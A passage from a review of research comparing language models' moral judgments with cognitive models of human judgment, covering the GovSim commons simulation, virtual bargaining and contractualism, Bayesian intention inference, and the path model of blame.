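Researchers have also put the "what if everyone did this?" idea into prompts. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 grow back to only 50, which isn't enough for everyone to take 15 again the next month. The agents choose their catches privately and then talk.

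Across this version and two similar ones about grazing and pollution, the best of 15 language models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs. Most models exhausted it within two months. Piatti and colleagues then added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, which it specified. With this addition, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

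*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version, with only three runs per setup for the models from the original study. With the added sentence, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini went from surviving one month to all 12, and two Llama 3 models went from two months to 12. Two older Llama 2 models still failed in the first month. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 survived all 12 months without the sentence.

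The sentence clearly works, but it may not work by universalization, because it also gives the agents the answer to an arithmetic problem. GPT-4o's results suggest that this answer matters. Its agents each caught an average of 71 tons over the year without the sentence and 116 tons with it, when 120 tons was sustainable. One would expect this increase if the agents used the figure in the sentence as a quota.

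GovSim also lacks the feature that made the story about John informative. All five agents really are fishing, so an agent that cared only about its own future catch would also have good reason to hold back. John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so the only reason for him not to use it is what would hypothetically happen if everyone did.

Language models do state the argument. In a mixed group that Curvo and colleagues set up, a DeepSeek-V3 agent warned a GPT-4o-mini agent, which had just taken 20 tons, that the lake couldn't recover if they all fished more. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed and offered to take 10. But behavior also depended on the story. When the mathematics stayed the same but the shared resource became household trash that the agents had to clear, GPT-4o-mini lasted all 12 months without the added sentence.

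### The missing test

A direct test would give current language models the fishing story and newly written stories with the same structure, and say each time that nobody else will act. It would vary the number of interested people across two thresholds and include a version with no threshold. The item with eight interested people is especially useful because universalization predicts disapproval at the lake that collapses at seven hooks and approval at the one that collapses at 13, while the outcome, rule, norm and pessimist accounts each predict the same verdict for both lakes. The sampling temperature changes how steep the drop in approval looks, but not which side of the threshold it falls on.

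Researchers should ask for the estimates of U in separate conversations, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. They could then fit τ and β for each language model, using its own estimates, and compare the equation with its rivals on stories not used in the fitting. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes universalization as a simplified form of bargaining that AI systems could use, but reports tests only of prompts for rules and simulated bargaining. A prompting study would need one condition that gives the sustainable figure without mentioning everyone else, and another that asks "What if everyone did this?" without giving the figure.

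Each language model should also be tested with and without step-by-step reasoning. Awad and colleagues expect universalization to be slow and effortful in people, because imagining a world where everyone feels free to act takes a lot of information. If the same holds for language models, their verdicts could stay flat as n rises when they answer immediately, but drop at the threshold when they reason first.

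## Do language models judge by what the affected people would agree to?

When an act affects only one or two other people, someone judging it can skip the thought experiment about everyone and ask whether those people would agree. A hungry office worker may take a granola bar from a colleague's desk because the colleague would surely have said yes. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would presumably consent. Virtual bargaining means imagining the deal the affected people would strike if they could negotiate, and judging the act by that deal. Misyak and Chater (2014) proposed the idea in *Virtual bargaining* to explain how people choose in games where the outcome depends on what the others do. The psychologist Sydney Levine and her co-authors then turned it into a model of moral judgment.

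In their main test case, a wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank $1 million to paint his neighbor's house blue. The neighbor is on vacation, Hank can't reach him, and the stranger wants an answer today. A person who judges by rules will say no, because only the owner may alter a house. A person who wants the money to do the most good might tell Hank to accept and give it all to charity. But if Hank and his neighbor could talk, they would probably agree to paint the house and share the money.

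Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making*, give the chance that someone will call the act acceptable as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g × (offer − b × comp)))

Here "offer" is the value of the stranger's money, and "comp" is the value of the compensation a person would demand for letting someone do this to their own property. The parameter b sets how far the offer must exceed that compensation, to allow for trouble and hard feelings. The parameter g controls how sharply approval rises once the offer is large enough. If g is 1, b is 2 and the offer is 5, the chance of approval is 73% when comp is 2 and 27% when comp is 3.

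These numbers are in units of value, which Levine and colleagues calculate by raising dollars to a power they estimated at 0.25. On that scale, an offer of 5 is $625, and compensation of 2 or 3 is $16 or $81. A b of 2 then means that the offer in dollars must be 16 times the compensation before approval reaches 50%. Similarly, $1 million is worth only ten times as much as $100. The full conversion also makes losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, which this example leaves out. The values of 1 and 2 are only for illustration, because the 2018 paper reports neither g nor b, though it does report a correlation of 0.935 between the model's predictions and people's answers.

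In a longer paper, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, used a simpler regression instead of this equation:

log odds of approval = constant + 0.136 × log(offer) − 0.212 × log(comp)

The log odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and both amounts are now in dollars. By this estimate, if the neighbor would demand ten times as much, the stranger has to offer about 36 times as much to keep approval the same.

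### What people think Hank should do

Both papers analyze an experiment in which 360 people judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the neighbor's mailbox to demolishing his house. Each person saw either one offer, between $100 and $1 million, or a version in which the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son. Another 100 people said how much Hank would have to be paid to allow the same damage to his own property. Levine and colleagues set comp to the 90th percentile of those demands, on the theory that people want to be fairly sure the money would satisfy even a neighbor who would demand a lot.

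Approval rose with the offer and fell with the compensation. Under a strict rule against touching other people's property, neither should matter. Under a milder rule that treats worse damage as a worse violation, only the damage should matter. The experiment therefore counts against both rules as explanations of average approval, but not against judging by outcomes, because the total gain also rises with the offer and falls with the damage. For the same reason, the equation for virtual bargaining would fit the answers of someone who had never thought about agreement.

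To separate these explanations, Levine and colleagues asked how much of the money Hank should give his neighbor. If only the total gain counts, Hank can keep everything. If the judge also assumes that an extra dollar does more good for someone who has less, Hank should split the money evenly, however small the damage. If Hank cares somewhat about his neighbor, he should pay for the damage but has no reason to offer half. Bargaining could plausibly lead him either to pay for the damage or to split the money evenly. Many people chose exactly half. When the money Hank was offered was enough to compensate his neighbor, most of the remaining answers followed the size of the damage. When it was too little, people often said that Hank should hand over all of it.

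A mixture of concern for the total and concern for the neighbor could still produce this pattern, so a second study presented 163 people with a case involving two strangers. Hank can earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a man he picked from the phone book. That same day, he read that painters had repainted Carol's house by mistake. If Hank just wants to help people with unwanted paint, he has as much reason to pay Carol as Steve. But 42% of participants said he should accept and pay only Steve, about 10% said he should pay both, and nobody said he should pay only Carol. Another 42% said he should refuse, and 2% chose charity.

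The 2018 paper has a similar control, in which the neighbor's house turns blue through someone else's mistake and Hank happens to receive $1 million with no conditions. People still thought he should give the neighbor something, but usually only enough to repaint the house, and hardly anyone suggested half. The even split therefore seems to depend on Hank profiting from what he did to the house.

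These results fit agreement better than a simple sum of benefits, but other explanations are possible. Levine and colleagues point out that Hank might pay Steve to avoid angering him, which would also explain why Carol gets nothing. Some people may not regard the deal as moral at all. When 24 people answered open questions about Hank, 74% said he should take the offer, but only 43% said there was an ethical way to do so.

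A third study described the neighbor as reasonable and likely to agree, or as unreasonable and likely to refuse even if the deal would leave him better off. A first run with 145 people was inconclusive. In a second run with 582, people were clearly more likely to say that Hank should accept and share the money when the neighbor was reasonable. This is good evidence that people consider what the particular neighbor would say, though the unreasonable neighbor was also described as "incredibly protective of his house", so painting it might hurt him more.

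The averages also include a large group of participants, about 60%, who rejected every case they saw, leaving aside the threat to Hank's son. When Levine and colleagues removed them, the weight on compensation rose from 0.212 to 0.359, while the weight on the offer fell from 0.136 to 0.073. If the share of people who rejected every case had been the same at every offer, removing them should have increased both weights. Larger offers therefore probably raised approval partly by reducing that share.

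### Agreement as the ideal, rules as the shortcut

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for why so many people follow the rule even though they can imagine a negotiation. Resource rationality means choosing how hard to think by weighing the gain in accuracy against the effort. On this theory, the ideal moral judgment is what everyone affected would agree to, and people usually settle for a way of estimating it that takes less effort.

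Levine and colleagues illustrate the ideal with a result from the mathematician John Nash, who argued that two rational bargainers will choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. Suppose they are dividing ten tokens, which the first person can cash in for $1 apiece and the second for $2. The total is highest, at $20, if the second person gets every token, but the first person would never agree to that. If the second person gets k tokens, the product of the gains is

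(10 − k) × 2k

which is highest at k = 5. Each person then gets five tokens, worth $5 to one and $10 to the other. The total falls to $15, but both are better off than they would be without a deal.

People can save effort by imagining a negotiation instead of holding it, or by reusing the result of an earlier one. They can also settle many cases at once, either by agreeing on how much each person's welfare counts and then adding it up, or by agreeing on a rule. In virtual bargaining, people imagine negotiating a single case, while in universalization they imagine negotiating a rule. They can apply a rule such as "Don't touch other people's property" without imagining any negotiation. The theory therefore treats rules and sums of welfare as approximations to contractualism, though philosophers usually present them as its rivals.

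The theory predicts that people will think harder when a case is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they suspect they would personally gain from a new deal. *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* (Trujillo, Zhang et al., 2025) tested the prediction about stakes with a probabilistic model in which a person either follows the rule or bargains. About a third of participants followed the rule when stakes were low and bargained when stakes were high. Another third always followed the rule, and the rest always bargained. A model with the opposite prediction, that people bargain when little is at stake, did not fit the data.

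These proportions matter for any comparison with a language model. Suppose bargaining supports breaking the rule. At low stakes, only the constant bargainers approve, about 33% of people, and at high stakes the switchers also approve, raising the total to 67%. As in the fishing study, a single equation fitted to those averages would describe a mild shift that no individual makes.

### What the critics say

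*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that published the theory, invited commentaries from other researchers, some of whom dispute the claim that agreement is the ideal. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two outcomes that count as rational under Nash's theory. More than 80% called one outcome immoral, and a plurality called the other immoral. This is a serious problem if people's idea of morality is supposed to follow the product of gains. Levine and colleagues had already conceded part of the problem in their original article, where they describe a desperate worker who accepts terrible pay because the alternative is worse. They note that many people find this wrong even though both sides gain, and suggest that people may be applying a rule that a whole society would agree to, since anyone might end up on the weak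 side of a bargain.

Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, trace the difficulty to the theory's failure to distinguish a deal between people who each pursue their own interests from a principle that people could justify to each other. They argue that the theory needs standards of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest, especially when one side is much stronger. Hank's case can't settle this because he and his neighbor have roughly equal bargaining positions, so a fair deal and a shrewd deal both allow an even split.

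Other critics doubt that agreement covers enough of morality. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd says the theory can't easily explain judgments about animals or people not yet born, and understates what rival theories can explain. In *The difference between street parking and slavery*, Stanford and Poulin argue that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside. People feel free to renegotiate parking rules, but not to make slavery acceptable by agreeing to it.

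Kardos criticizes the claim about effort in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, arguing that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which kind of moral thinking people use. Dilemmas about killing one person to save several seem to support him, because many people follow the rule against killing even though the stakes are very high.

In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that the commentaries help to clarify the theory's limits, and they revise it in response. The original article had already excluded some judgments, such as condemnation of victimless acts and the sense of duty to one's own children. None of this refutes the equation for Hank's case, which concerns two adults and a sum of money. But given these limits, a good fit to that case would provide little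 evidence about how a person or a language model judges cruelty to animals.

### Three language models at low and high stakes

Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction about stakes on both people and language models. Each of 200 people read one version of one case. In the triage case, the doctor's ten patients have symptoms of either low to medium or medium to high severity. In the property case, the stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbors' front doors blue. The researchers gave each question 50 times to the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral. Developers have since replaced all three, so the results describe an early generation of models. The table shows average acceptability ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, first at low stakes and then at high stakes.

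| | Treat the first patient in line | Treat someone else first | Turn the stranger away | Accept the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.4 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.4 → 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 3.3 → 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 6.0 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 5.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 3.5 → 5.1 |

All four changes in people's ratings were statistically significant and in the predicted direction. GPT-4's changes were too, except that its rating for turning the stranger away stayed at 7. Stakes had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's ratings, and had a significant effect on Mixtral's only for accepting the offer.

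In the triage case, people rated treating the first patient as more acceptable at low stakes, but treating someone else as more acceptable at high stakes. GPT-4's ratings shifted in the same direction but still favored the first patient at high stakes. When Wu and colleagues asked whom the doctor should ideally treat first, GPT-4 named the first patient every time, at both low and high stakes.

GPT-3.5 gave too few usable ratings for its result to mean much. It often failed the comprehension questions or declined to give a number, which left only 33 usable ratings out of 100 for treating the first patient and 21 out of 100 for treating someone else. The reported degrees of freedom imply that one of the averages in the first comparison comes from just two ratings. Statistical significance is misleading for GPT-4 too. Its approval of accepting the offer rose by only 0.5 points, compared with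 0.9 for people, but its test statistic was almost twice as large (5.4 compared with 2.9) because repeated runs of GPT-4 hardly differed.

### Why rising stakes say little about how a judge thinks

Wu and colleagues read the change in people's ratings as evidence that people switch from a rule to more effortful thinking. But a judge who never switches could show the same change. In the virtual bargaining equation, suppose b is 2, g is a low 0.1, and each neighbor would want $500 for a blue door. When the offer per door rises from $5,000 at low stakes to $500,000 at high stakes, the chance of approval rises from 47% to 85%, although the judge bargains both times. The stranger's money is both the stakes and an input to the bargain, so the property case can't separate their effects.

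The triage case is better designed, because the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest is the same at both levels of stakes. If harm grew evenly along the severity scale, someone who adds up harms would see no more reason to skip the line at high stakes than at low stakes. But going from moderate to severe symptoms may mean going from discomfort to danger of death. The benefit of treating the sickest patient first would then grow with the stakes, and again people could respond differently without changing how they judge. Each person also saw only one level of stakes, so the ratings can't show whether any individual changed how they judged.

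The payments people suggested are stronger evidence. At high stakes, many people wanted Hank to give the neighbors half the money. At low stakes, the suggestions didn't cluster at half, and more people suggested small sums. A general tendency to approve when more money is offered doesn't explain this. The language models' payments hardly depended on the stakes. GPT-4 usually suggested a small share, which probably represents compensation for the paint. GPT-3.5 suggested either compensation or most of the money.

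Mixtral almost always said that the neighbors should get nothing, a deal few of them would agree to. Its approval of accepting the offer rose by 1.6 points, more than people's did, so a researcher who looked only at the ratings might think it the most human-like of the three models in its response to money.

It is also unclear what "more effort" could mean for these models, because Wu and colleagues told them to give their ratings as a single number, and a language model does roughly the same amount of computing for each token. Current models can reason at length before answering, so researchers could now measure whether they write more when the stakes rise, and whether the extra reasoning addresses what the neighbor would accept. The story of Steve and Carol would still be more informative than raising the stakes again, because it separates agreement from general benevolence. Researchers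 could combine it with the reasonable and unreasonable neighbors and check whether a language model's answers change as people's do.

### A proposal to build AI systems this way

In their 2025 paper on AI alignment, Levine and colleagues recommend the theory as a design for AI systems. They argue that people with different values could accept a system that acts on what everyone affected would agree to, since nobody would be imposing their own values on the rest. The system would normally follow rules, because they take little computation to apply, but it would also take their purpose into account. In one of their examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m. If every neighbor has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, a system that treated the ban as a stand-in for the neighbors' wishes could allow an exception.

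The paper suggests a formula for choosing between methods of judgment, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation:

value of a method = expected product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method

Suppose following a rule gives two people a gain of 2 each, and bargaining gives them 3 each. Each method's value is the product of the two gains minus a penalty, which is 1 for the rule and 7 for bargaining. The rule is worth 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 and bargaining 3 × 3 − 7 = 2, so the system should follow the rule. If the stakes double, the gains double but the penalties stay the same. The rule is then worth 4 × 4 − 1 = 15 and bargaining 6 × 6 − 7 = 29, so the system should bargain.

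The numbers would also double if someone measured the same gains in units half the size. When a system only compares deals by Nash's product, a change of units multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But if the system also subtracts an amount for the computing it uses, a change of units can change its decision. A developer would have to decide how much computing a given human gain is worth, and that choice would determine when the system stops following rules. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way of making the theory precise, and they did not use it in their experiment.

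Levine and colleagues tested prompts on four reasoning models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. They developed the prompts on 130 cases based on the human research, then wrote 240 cases about AI agents. In one, an agent must decide whether to open a colleague's protected file when it can't reach the colleague. In the 120 easy cases, the rule and an imagined negotiation give the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, everyone would benefit if the agent broke the rule.

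Each model received four kinds of prompt. One asked only for a decision, one told the model to apply the relevant rules, and one told it to simulate a negotiation. The fourth told it to choose between rules and negotiation according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. With the rules prompt, the models used few tokens and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. With the negotiation prompt, they were nearly perfect on both but used the most tokens. With the fourth prompt, they mostly applied rules to the easy cases and more often simulated a negotiation for the hard ones, so their accuracy and token use both fell in between. The smallest model, o4-mini, gained the most from this prompt.

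The experiment shows that these models can follow instructions to reason in different ways. It doesn't show that negotiation leads to better moral judgments, because Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key and used the result of an imagined negotiation as the right answer to the hard cases. A model told to negotiate was therefore using the same method that produced those answers. Many people would have failed the test, judging by the 42% who wanted Hank to turn down the money for painting Steve's house.

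The prompt that simply asks for a decision comes closest to showing how these models judge without being told what to consider. With that prompt they were still reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard cases. They must therefore have approved many of the exceptions that a negotiation would support, whereas GPT-4 in 2024 always rated turning away Hank's stranger 7 or higher. But everyone gains in the hard cases, so a model that only added up the benefits would approve the same exceptions.

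## Do language models infer intentions as a Bayesian observer would?

The stories about John and Hank say what each man wants. More often, an observer sees only what someone did and has to work out why. A physician who tells a newspaper about a colleague's fraud may want to protect the public or to ruin the colleague, and most people would judge the two differently. Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals by asking which goals would make the observed action a sensible plan. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

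P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal), called the prior, is how likely the goal seemed before the action. P(action | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to take that action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products must be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the physician wants to help and a 20% chance that the physician wants to harm the colleague. A helpful physician would usually choose a quieter channel and go to the press only 10% of the time, while a spiteful one would do so 60% of the time. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the helpful motive and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for the harmful one, so after the newspaper story the chance of a harmful motive is 0.12 / (0.08 + 0.12), or 60%. A more trusting observer, who began with a 2% chance of spite, would end at only 11%.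 Both observers follow Bayes' rule exactly, so a disagreement between a language model and a person about a motive doesn't by itself show that either reasons badly.

The "planning" part supplies P(action | goal). In the model from *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025), the probability of an action falls exponentially with the estimated cost of reaching the goal through that action. This is the softmax rule from the first section, applied to the person acting rather than the person judging.

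### What the agent intended and what he only foresaw

An action usually has several effects, and the agent may want only some of them. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) built a cognitive model that separates the effects the agent wants from the rest. They use trolley problems as examples. In the standard version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a man called Hank can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person.

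The cognitive model starts with a diagram of the decision, which links the switch to the track the trolley takes, the people it hits, the people who die and the value Hank puts on each life. It finds the plan with the highest expected value and the outcome Hank can foresee from it. Then it deletes parts of the diagram and recomputes the best plan. The intended effects are the smallest set of parts whose removal would change the plan. Hank would still throw the switch if the one person on the side track were not there, so that person's death is a side effect, but he would not throw it if the five were not there, so he intends to save them.

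In a variant, the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley stops only if it hits the man on the loop. Hank would have no reason to throw the switch if the trolley weren't going to hit the man, so he intends the collision. He still doesn't intend the man's death, because a collision that the man survived would also stop the trolley. Earlier research found that people judge throwing the switch less permissible in this variant than in the original case, although the same number of people live and die in both.

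The observer usually doesn't know what Hank values. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave their simulated observer a 10% prior that Hank wants to kill as many people as possible. If he doesn't, the observer assigns each track an independent 5% chance that he wants the people on it dead. Because the value he places on lives varies randomly, a well-meaning Hank sometimes chooses badly. He diverts the trolley in 5/6 of cases where doing so kills one person instead of five, and in 1/6 of cases where it kills five instead of one.

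Before Hank acts, these settings give a 14.5% chance that he wants the people on the side track dead. If he sacrifices one person to save five, Bayes' rule lowers it to about 8%. If he sacrifices five to save one, it rises to about 49%. Calling that chance h, the model then combines intention and outcome:

P(permissible) = 0.8 × S(7 × (0.3 − h)) + 0.2 × S(0.3 × net lives saved)

S is the logistic curve from the first section. The chance of approval is 81% for saving the five and 22% for saving the one. If an observer had some other reason to be 60% sure that Hank wanted the one person dead, the chance of approval for saving the five would drop to 24%, even though the outcome would be the same.

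Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 versions of a trolley problem, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on the tracks. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated where Hank fell between believing that all lives count equally and believing that only loved ones count. The model also infers whether Hank favors loved ones. It starts with a 55% chance that he does, in which case his brother counts as much as 30 strangers.

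The predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.97, or 0.95 when the model used only three of its five main parameters. The fit is impressive, but it covers a few dozen averages and was not tested on held-out items. All 11 versions of the scenario have the ordinary side track, so the experiment tested only the inference from Hank's choice to his desires. The only evidence for the deletion test is that it orders cases like the loop correctly.

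### Checking each link

A test on a language model needs the inferred goal and the moral verdict for the same items, and preferably the inputs to the inference. Researchers could ask in separate conversations how likely each goal was beforehand, how likely someone with each goal would be to act this way, how likely each goal is given the action, and whether the act was acceptable. Bayes' rule determines what the third answer should be from the first two. A language model that gives the prior and action probabilities in the physician example should put the chance of spite at 60% after the action. If its answer stays at 20%, it has not updated on the action. Researchers can then fit the permissibility equation to the verdicts, using the language model's own motive judgments as inputs. A difference from people would show up in the prior, the action probabilities or the weight on intention, which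 are distinct failings.

The wording of the question needs care because people asked what someone is thinking tend to offer an explanation, which may not be the most likely belief. Ying and colleagues had 41 people rank descriptions of what a player hunting for keys believed. The rankings correlated at only 0.36 with the probability that a description was true, but at 0.81 with how much the belief caused the player's moves.

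No published study appears to have fitted an inverse-planning model to a language model's moral judgments. The direct comparisons with a Bayesian observer use other tasks. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 guess which trophy a game-show contestant wanted, and *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) concerns guesses about an agent's preferences.

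The closest study of moral judgment measured the second link without fitting an equation. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write dilemmas from causal diagrams. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park, so the neighborhood can't use it for a while. Versions of the dilemma differ in whether this harm is a means to her goal or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor causes it or fails to stop a colleague from causing it. A hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated 80 of these items for how permissible the act was and whether the agent intended the harm.

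People and both language models gave higher intention ratings and lower permissibility ratings when the harm was a means, and also when it was avoidable. Across items, the two ratings were negatively correlated for people and both models, but more weakly for the models. Fränken and colleagues report that the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating when asked about intention. Such limited variation weakens correlations, so the difference may reflect a tendency to avoid answering more than a different way of judging. The causal diagrams are close to what the 2015 model takes as input, so someone could still run that model on these items.

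### The whistleblowing physician

Wu and Dreher's study, introduced in the first section, has richer data on motives. The physician, Dr. Bauer, either keeps quiet about the colleague's fraud or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. The human ratings come from an earlier project in which 125 people read the story as if it had just happened on their own team, and another 742 read it as something they had heard about later. They rated 12 statements about Bauer's motives and 16 character traits on a six-point scale. For each version of the story and each of Bauer's four choices, Wu and Dreher collected 200 responses from each of five language models, assigning the model an age, gender and student status each time.

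The language models' average character ratings correlated strongly with people's, at 0.90 to 0.95 in the first-hand comparison and 0.75 to 0.94 in the second-hand one, but each correlation is calculated from only four averages. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated silence and going to the newspaper almost identically (4.09 and 4.08), while people rated them 2.70 and 3.38.

People and language models differ much more in the motives they infer. Every language model rated Bauer as more eager to help others if Bauer reported the fraud, but people did not. In Bayesian terms, people answered as if a helpful physician were no more likely to report the fraud than an unhelpful one, while the language models answered as if a helpful physician were much more likely to report it. People and language models also differed in another way in their average ratings of hostile motives (wanting to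 harm, humiliate or discredit others) in the first-hand version.

| | Silence | Compliance department | Authorities | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.06 | 1.98 | 2.50 | 3.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| GPT-4o | 1.61 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.55 | 1.31 | 1.49 | 2.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.84 | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.67 |

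In every row, spite ratings are higher for reporting to the newspaper than to the compliance department, as they should be if spiteful people favor publicity. The difference is 1.70 points for people and between 0.23 and 1.32 for the language models. The models' smaller difference could come from a lower prior for spite or from a belief that well-meaning people often go to the press. We can't tell which from these ratings, because they aren't probabilities and nobody asked how common spite is or how often well-meaning people go to the press.

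Wu and Dreher also estimated how motives relate to character, holding Bauer's choice constant. People who saw more hostility rated Bauer's character lower, with a coefficient of −0.13 to −0.15. For most of the language models, the coefficient was between −0.07 and +0.01, and the difference from people was statistically significant for all except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They advise caution about this result. Each language model gave its motive and character ratings in one response, and people also rated both, so the coefficients don't show that anyone inferred a motive first and then used it to judge character. The ratings also cluster at the ends of the scale, which can distort a coefficient. Depending on the language model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the top rating to all three statements about duty, and Gemini always did so when Bauer told the compliance department or the authorities. The hostility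 ratings in the table cluster at the bottom of the scale. The study also used only one story, which was about whistleblowing.

### A low prior for malice

A language model might give low ratings for hostility because nothing in the story leads it to infer hostility, or because training has discouraged it from accusing people. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to distinguish these explanations in Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a motive from the network's internal activity, on 70 everyday events written with different stated motives. They then compared each of Gemma's ratings with the probe's reading from just before the rating, putting both on a scale where 1 corresponds to texts that state the motive and 0 to texts that state its opposite.

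When Bauer told the compliance department, the probe reading for hostility was 0.10 and Gemma's rating was −0.02, a difference well within the margin of error. For wanting to help others, the probe reading was 0.05 and the rating was 0.79. So Gemma does not seem to represent malice that is missing from its ratings, but its ratings indicate a stronger wish to help than the probe detects. A probe detects only what lies along one direction in the network's activity, so some of that wish to help could be represented elsewhere.

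The free-text answers bear more directly on the Bayesian question. In a parallel story about an insurance company, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people, depending on what the employee did, said the employee wanted to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma gave that motive in at most 1% of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%, whereas adding a sentence about moving an armchair left it at 7% or less. An observer with a very low prior for malice would behave like this. In the physician example, raising the prior from 2% to 50% would raise the final chance of spite from 11% to 86%. However, the people in the original experiment never read a version with a grudge, so it is unclear whether Gemma responds to one as strongly as they would.

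The charitable pattern also appears in recent models. Wu and Shi gave the physician story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, asking for one rating per request. In the version where Bauer reported the fraud, all four models rated Bauer's eagerness to help higher than people did (by 0.59 to 1.59 points) and Bauer's hostility lower (by 0.08 to 1.71 points).

### The path model of blame

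People often blame each other for harm that nobody wanted. The path model of blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues published in 2014, describes the order in which an observer considers different facts. The observer first asks whether the person caused the harm, and then whether they did so intentionally. If the harm was intentional, blame depends on whether the person's reasons justify the act. If it was unintentional, blame depends on whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to.

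Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) drew on this and related theories to test 32 language models in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. In one of their stories, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader pick one of two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning one of them and picks it anyway. A soldier who also knows carries out the order. The language model rates how responsible each of the three is, and how much blame each deserves, on a scale of no, low, medium and high. Other stories come from conflicts described on Reddit. Two psychology experts answered 8,800 questions in English and Chinese, and Yu and colleagues kept the 7,639 on which the experts agreed.

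Grok-4.3 did best, matching the experts on 58% of questions. Its rankings of the people in a story had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' rankings. Always giving the most common answer scores 41% on responsibility. A hand-written rule given the correct values of five features (intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, control and obligation) scored 34% on responsibility and 47% on blame. Telling the models to consider these features raised their average score from 40.5% to 41.9%, and just asking them to reason step by step raised it to 43.1%.

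Yu and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five small open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Probes decoded all five features from this activity better than chance, and in the larger models they identified intention and obligation with close to 90% accuracy. The researchers then shifted the activity along each probe's direction just before the model answered. In all five models, strengthening intention or obligation in the later-middle layers raised judgments of responsibility and blame, and weakening them lowered both. Random shifts of the same size had this effect less consistently. Shifting control, meaning the practical ability to prevent the harm, had the least reliable effect.

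These results show that some of the right features affect the answers. They don't test the path model's main claim, that which features are relevant depends on whether the harm was intentional. A judge who added up all five features would pass the same tests. The hand-written rule comes from earlier work by Mao and Gratch and is not the path model. In this benchmark, "intention" means acting deliberately, whether or not the person wanted the harm, so the platoon leader who orders the strike counts as acting intentionally even if he hopes the workers will escape.

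Testing the path model's branches would require stories that independently vary whether the agent wanted the harm, could have prevented it and had a good reason. According to the model, the ability to prevent the harm should matter a great deal to blame for an accident and much less for a deliberate injury, while a good reason should excuse only a deliberate injury.

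## Do language models assign blame by output or by effort?

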